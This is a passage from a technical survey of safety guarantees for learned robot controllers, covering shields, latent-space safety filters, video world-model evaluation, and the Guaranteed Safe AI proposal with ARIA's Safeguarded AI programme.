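| Cart and pole, balance only | 200.0, 100% | 200.0, 100% | 188.0, 91.0% |
| Cart and pole, while moving | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
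| Mountain car | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

The shield was perfectly safe at the end of training in all ten tasks. It also earned the highest return in the mountain car task, but in the second cart-and-pole task its return was about 80% lower than that of the unsafe learners. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it started with a backup policy and an invariant set, which the other two learners lacked.

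The program starts from random experience, and there were some violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had accurate uncertainty estimates. The perfect scores don't reflect these violations, and the theorem doesn't cover this period because it assumes accurate estimates from the start. A designer could instead collect the first data with the backup policy, which should be safe, but the model would learn little about other actions.

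The learner can explore freely because it practises inside the dynamics model, in simulated trajectories of 16 steps. On the cart and pole, it learned more than ten times faster than the two model-free learners. Its policy was still unsafe by itself at the end of training, and only the shield prevented violations. The guarantee applies to the policy and shield together, so the shield has to stay on after training. A pre-deployment check instead evaluates the policy that will run.

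Running a check at every step also takes time. With a model built from 1,000 observations of the cart and pole, a 20-step recovery check took 1.65 seconds, far too long for a machine that must react many times per second. Simulating 5,000 trajectories took 35.6 seconds, and confirming a tolerance of 0.0001 with 99% confidence would require about 46,000 trajectories.

### Finding a backup policy

The hopping robot in the table shows what happens when the invariant set is too small. It has one leg, 11 state variables and three motors, and it earns one point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. With a shield, it stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and earned exactly 1,000 points. The shield replaced the learned policy's action at every step, so the robot stood still and never hopped. This is a milder form of SafePILCO's deadlock, because the robot still runs and produces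 data, although the data only covers standing.

Goodall and Belardinelli built the backup policy by approximating the simulator's equations near the standing position with linear ones. This policy worked only close to that position, so the shield classified almost every other state as unrecoverable. A hopping robot spends much of its time in mid-air, where no controller can immediately make it stand still. They conclude that the shield's usefulness depends heavily on the backup policy and the size of its invariant set, and regard finding large invariant sets for such robots as an open problem.

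The theorem requires a set that the robot never leaves, but even the small set was not proven to meet this requirement. The researchers accepted a candidate set if the robot stayed inside it in 256 simulated trajectories. By the zero-violation formula for test runs, this bounds the risk of leaving at only about 1.2% per trajectory.

For the simpler tasks, the program computed the backup policies from the system's equations. The shield therefore depends on prior knowledge of the system as well as its learned model. Somebody has to understand the system well enough near one safe operating point to design a controller and prove that it works there. This is realistic for a car that can brake or an arm that can hold its position, but much harder for a system without a natural resting state.

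Curi and colleagues learn the backup policy as well. They consider all dynamics functions within a certain number of standard deviations of the model's mean and train a policy that keeps the safety cost low even under the worst of these functions at each step. At run time, their filter chooses the action closest to the learner's proposal among those after which the backup policy still has an acceptable expected cost. Engineers don't have to design a backup controller, but the real system must lie within the modelled range, and the backup policy must reduce the expected future cost from every safe state. If the model is wrong, both the proposed action and the backup policy can be unsafe.

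A whole-policy check is better when nobody can supply a backup. SafePILCO's swimming robot had no trusted controller or known invariant set, and its check needed neither. A whole-policy check also requires no computation during an episode. An action-level check is better when a reliable backup exists, because it can correct the policy's actions during an episode and lets the learner try any policy. But it requires knowing the current state at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger assume exact measurements, while Goodall and Belardinelli allow a small Gaussian error of known size, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in most of their tasks.

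## Systems observed through cameras and other raw data

SafePILCO needs a short list of measured numbers as its state. Its largest test, the swimming robot, had eight, whereas a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. An engineer whose robot handles an open bag of sweets can't replace the image with a few measurements, because no ordinary sensor can detect where each sweet is or how the bag is about to fold.

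A safe set is hard to define in pixels. A spilled sweet can land anywhere on the table, and a red pixel may belong to a sweet or to the bag, so no box of pixel values means "nothing has spilled". Gaussian processes also work badly on images, because a slight shift of the camera changes almost every pixel and the kernel would place two nearly identical scenes far apart. The data sets are larger too, and with 200,000 observations the kernel matrix has 40 billion entries and takes up about 320 gigabytes.

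Researchers have replaced these parts with neural networks. An *encoder* compresses recent images into a shorter list of numbers, the *internal state* (usually called the latent state). A *world model* predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action, so it is a dynamics model whose state variables are learned rather than chosen by hand. A classifier trained on images that people have labelled safe or unsafe replaces the safe set.

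### A safety filter on internal states

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter from these parts. The classifier gives each internal state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure. The program then learns a second score,

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Bigr\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the lowest classifier score the robot will meet if it always takes the best available action. Suppose the robot has just jerked the closed end of the bag upwards. Nothing has fallen out yet, so $\ell$ is positive, but if every action now ends in a spill, $V$ is negative. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier recognised a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over, while $V$ was already negative at step 14, when they began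 to tip.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks whether that state's $V$ is above a small threshold. If it isn't, the robot instead takes the action with the highest $V$. This backup action comes from the same model as the check, as in the filter by Curi and colleagues, so one wrong prediction can make both fail.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter for a real robot arm on 1,300 recorded trajectories, 150 of them demonstrations with spills. They tested it on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four it spilled a single sweet. The filter still worked with bags of other colours. With a stiffer brand of bag, it failed to prevent spills for two of the three varieties tested.

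The output is a yes-or-no decision based on an estimated score, $V$. Because $V$ is not a probability, a designer can't compare it with ε. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation lacks formal assurances and that the world model needs some unsafe data before it can predict unsafe outcomes. Collecting such data is tolerable when the failure is spilled sweets, but needing it brings back part of the problem that model-based checks were meant to solve.

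*AnySafe* (2025), a later paper from the same group, lets the user define failure at run time by supplying an image. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), also from that group, develops a filter that corrects actions smoothly instead of switching abruptly to the backup.

### Predictions outside the data

A Gaussian process has a large variance far from its data, but a neural world model may make predictions there with no sign that they are unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose world model had no data from inside one of the forbidden regions. When the car drove into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

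A newer safety filter uses several networks to predict the next internal state and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure in itself. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three from 1,000 random starting positions. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an earlier filter and 20% with the new one. Runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%.

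This method's only guarantee is for the disagreement threshold, which Seo and colleagues set so that the filter rarely flags familiar situations as unfamiliar. That limits false alarms, but a safety certificate would have to limit missed dangers. Seo and colleagues also point out that the model can be wrong in familiar situations.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, judge each action by the worst outcome that is plausible under the model. On a real robot arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The search for the worst outcome is approximate, so the safety score is an estimate. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, make the safety filter more cautious when the model's recent predictions do not match what the cameras show. They prove a coverage guarantee for the size of the uncertainty region, but this alone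 does not guarantee that the filtered actions are safe.

### What the camera does not show

A model can predict camera images perfectly and still miss a danger that the images don't show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a temperature limit of 72 °C. With an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time. A third version used infrared images only during training, when the model learned to predict them from ordinary images. It also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at more variable temperatures, because the robot had learned to respond to overheating without being able to tell exactly how hot the wax was.

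In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only model put the risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that went on to cause a spill. Kim and colleagues corrected this with *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from known failures. They recorded the predicted risk for 50 movements that ended in a spill and aimed to wrongly accept at most 12% of spills. The standard rule then sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 values. If a new spill is comparable to the recorded ones, its predicted risk is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks in the combined list, so it falls below the threshold and is wrongly accepted with probability at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

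In 50 new trials with a full bottle, the camera-only filter let the robot spill rice in 14%, close to the target. It also stopped 82% of harmless movements with an empty bottle, compared with 40% when the robot had a touch sensor. Calibration can make a filter with limited sensor data safe, but only by making it block many movements.

This output is a probability with a guarantee, but it measures something different from SafePILCO's $Q(\theta)$. It limits the chance of accepting a movement *given that the movement is unsafe*. The chance of a violation also depends on how often the policy proposes unsafe movements and how many movements it proposes in total per episode. If 17% of proposals are unsafe and the filter accepts 2% of those, the risk is 0.34% per action, which can add up to about 20% over 60 actions.

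Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used a 2% limit of this kind for a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. They asked how many safe actions a filter has to refuse because of the encoder. They grouped similar internal states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must either refuse all ten or accept the unsafe one. To refuse every recorded hazard, such a filter must therefore refuse at least the share of safe transitions that fall in mixed cells.

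That share was 96–97% for the world model's own internal state and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The filters they actually ran make finer distinctions, but the same encoder did better there too:

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| World model's internal state | 30% | 15.3% | 39% | 4% |
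| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 2.9% | 72% | 7% |

Both filters accepted about 2% of all hazards, as intended. But the world model's internal state did not record where the block was, so its filter accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. A guarantee that averages over all hazards can hide a much higher risk from one kind. The guarantee also covers only the random actions used for calibration, not a planner's own proposals, which Mootz and colleagues leave to future work.

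### Testing policies inside a video model

The filters check one action or a short sequence at a time. A video model can instead simulate a whole episode before the robot moves, which is closer to SafePILCO's original check. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would record after each movement. The policy acts on the generated images, and the model then generates the next ones.

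The researchers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. When the researchers altered the scenes with new objects, backgrounds or distractions, the best policy's predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the types of change.

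The output is a ranking of policies, along with estimates of their success rates that have no guarantee. These estimates can be inaccurate even when they correlate highly with the true success rates. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of episodes and the model predicts 50%, 40% and 30%, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 40 percentage points too low. Success also differs from safety, because a policy can complete its task after passing through an unsafe state.

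The model is more directly useful for finding dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues used it to generate scenes with hazards and test the policy in them. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. They reproduced both failures on a real robot with props. Such a test can reveal unsafe behaviour, but a policy may still be unsafe if the test finds no failures. The generated videos also contained errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere.

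Correlations have since risen. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. These are strong results for choosing between policies. However, even a success rate measured in 20 real runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

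The rankings can also be wrong. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some video models reversed the real order of two policies when they used only two computing steps to generate each prediction. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits the simulator's errors. A search inside the simulator would tend to find such policies, as with SafePILCO.

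For a certificate, the size and direction of the error matter more than the ranking of policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared video models with a conventional simulator and found that earlier models often showed failed grasps as successes. Its new model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7 points is harmless when one policy succeeds twice as often as another, but it is too large to check a 5% risk tolerance. Matched real trials, described in the section on test runs, could correct the estimated success rate and put an interval around it.

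### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes certificates for AI systems in general. In this scheme, a *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

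SafePILCO has the same structure on a small scale, with a Gaussian process, a safe set and a calculation of $Q(\theta)$. But it only estimates $Q(\theta)$, so the proven tubes and the Bayesian neural network certificates come closer to the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but not to be a complete model of the world. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution.

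Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a model outside narrow settings. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

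The robot experiments support the critics on the model, since a filter trained on a softer bag failed on a stiffer one. Specifying what counts as unsafe is just as difficult. People can label images of spilled sweets, but a household robot's specification would also have to cover scissors on laptops, plastic on stoves and many other hazards, including some that nobody has listed. For an AI system that gives advice or writes software for millions of people, even the list of relevant effects is open-ended.

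*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, addresses these objections and names Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive critiques. In online replies to Dickson, another co-author accepted most of his specific points but drew a different conclusion, arguing that powerful AI systems will attack infrastructure and that only mathematical proof can rule out every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. According to another reply, the verifier need not produce a formal proof, because a method that calculates a probability bound with a known rate of convergence would also count.

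The second reply makes the verifier easier to build but doesn't answer the objection about the world model. The argument about attacks is stronger, at least for software, because a program runs on a processor whose instructions are exactly defined. A model of a program can therefore be far more accurate than a model of a kitchen. But a proof still covers only the attacks that the model can represent.

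### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple launched a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers".

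That plan has changed a great deal. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

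The programme has also put cybersecurity ahead of physical systems. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, although the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. It is instead spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The formally verified operating-system kernel seL4 is a good precedent, having withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

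The new direction follows the proposal's strengths but postpones the test that critics considered hardest. Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare a running system with its model. Physical control remains a later aim, and its design combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
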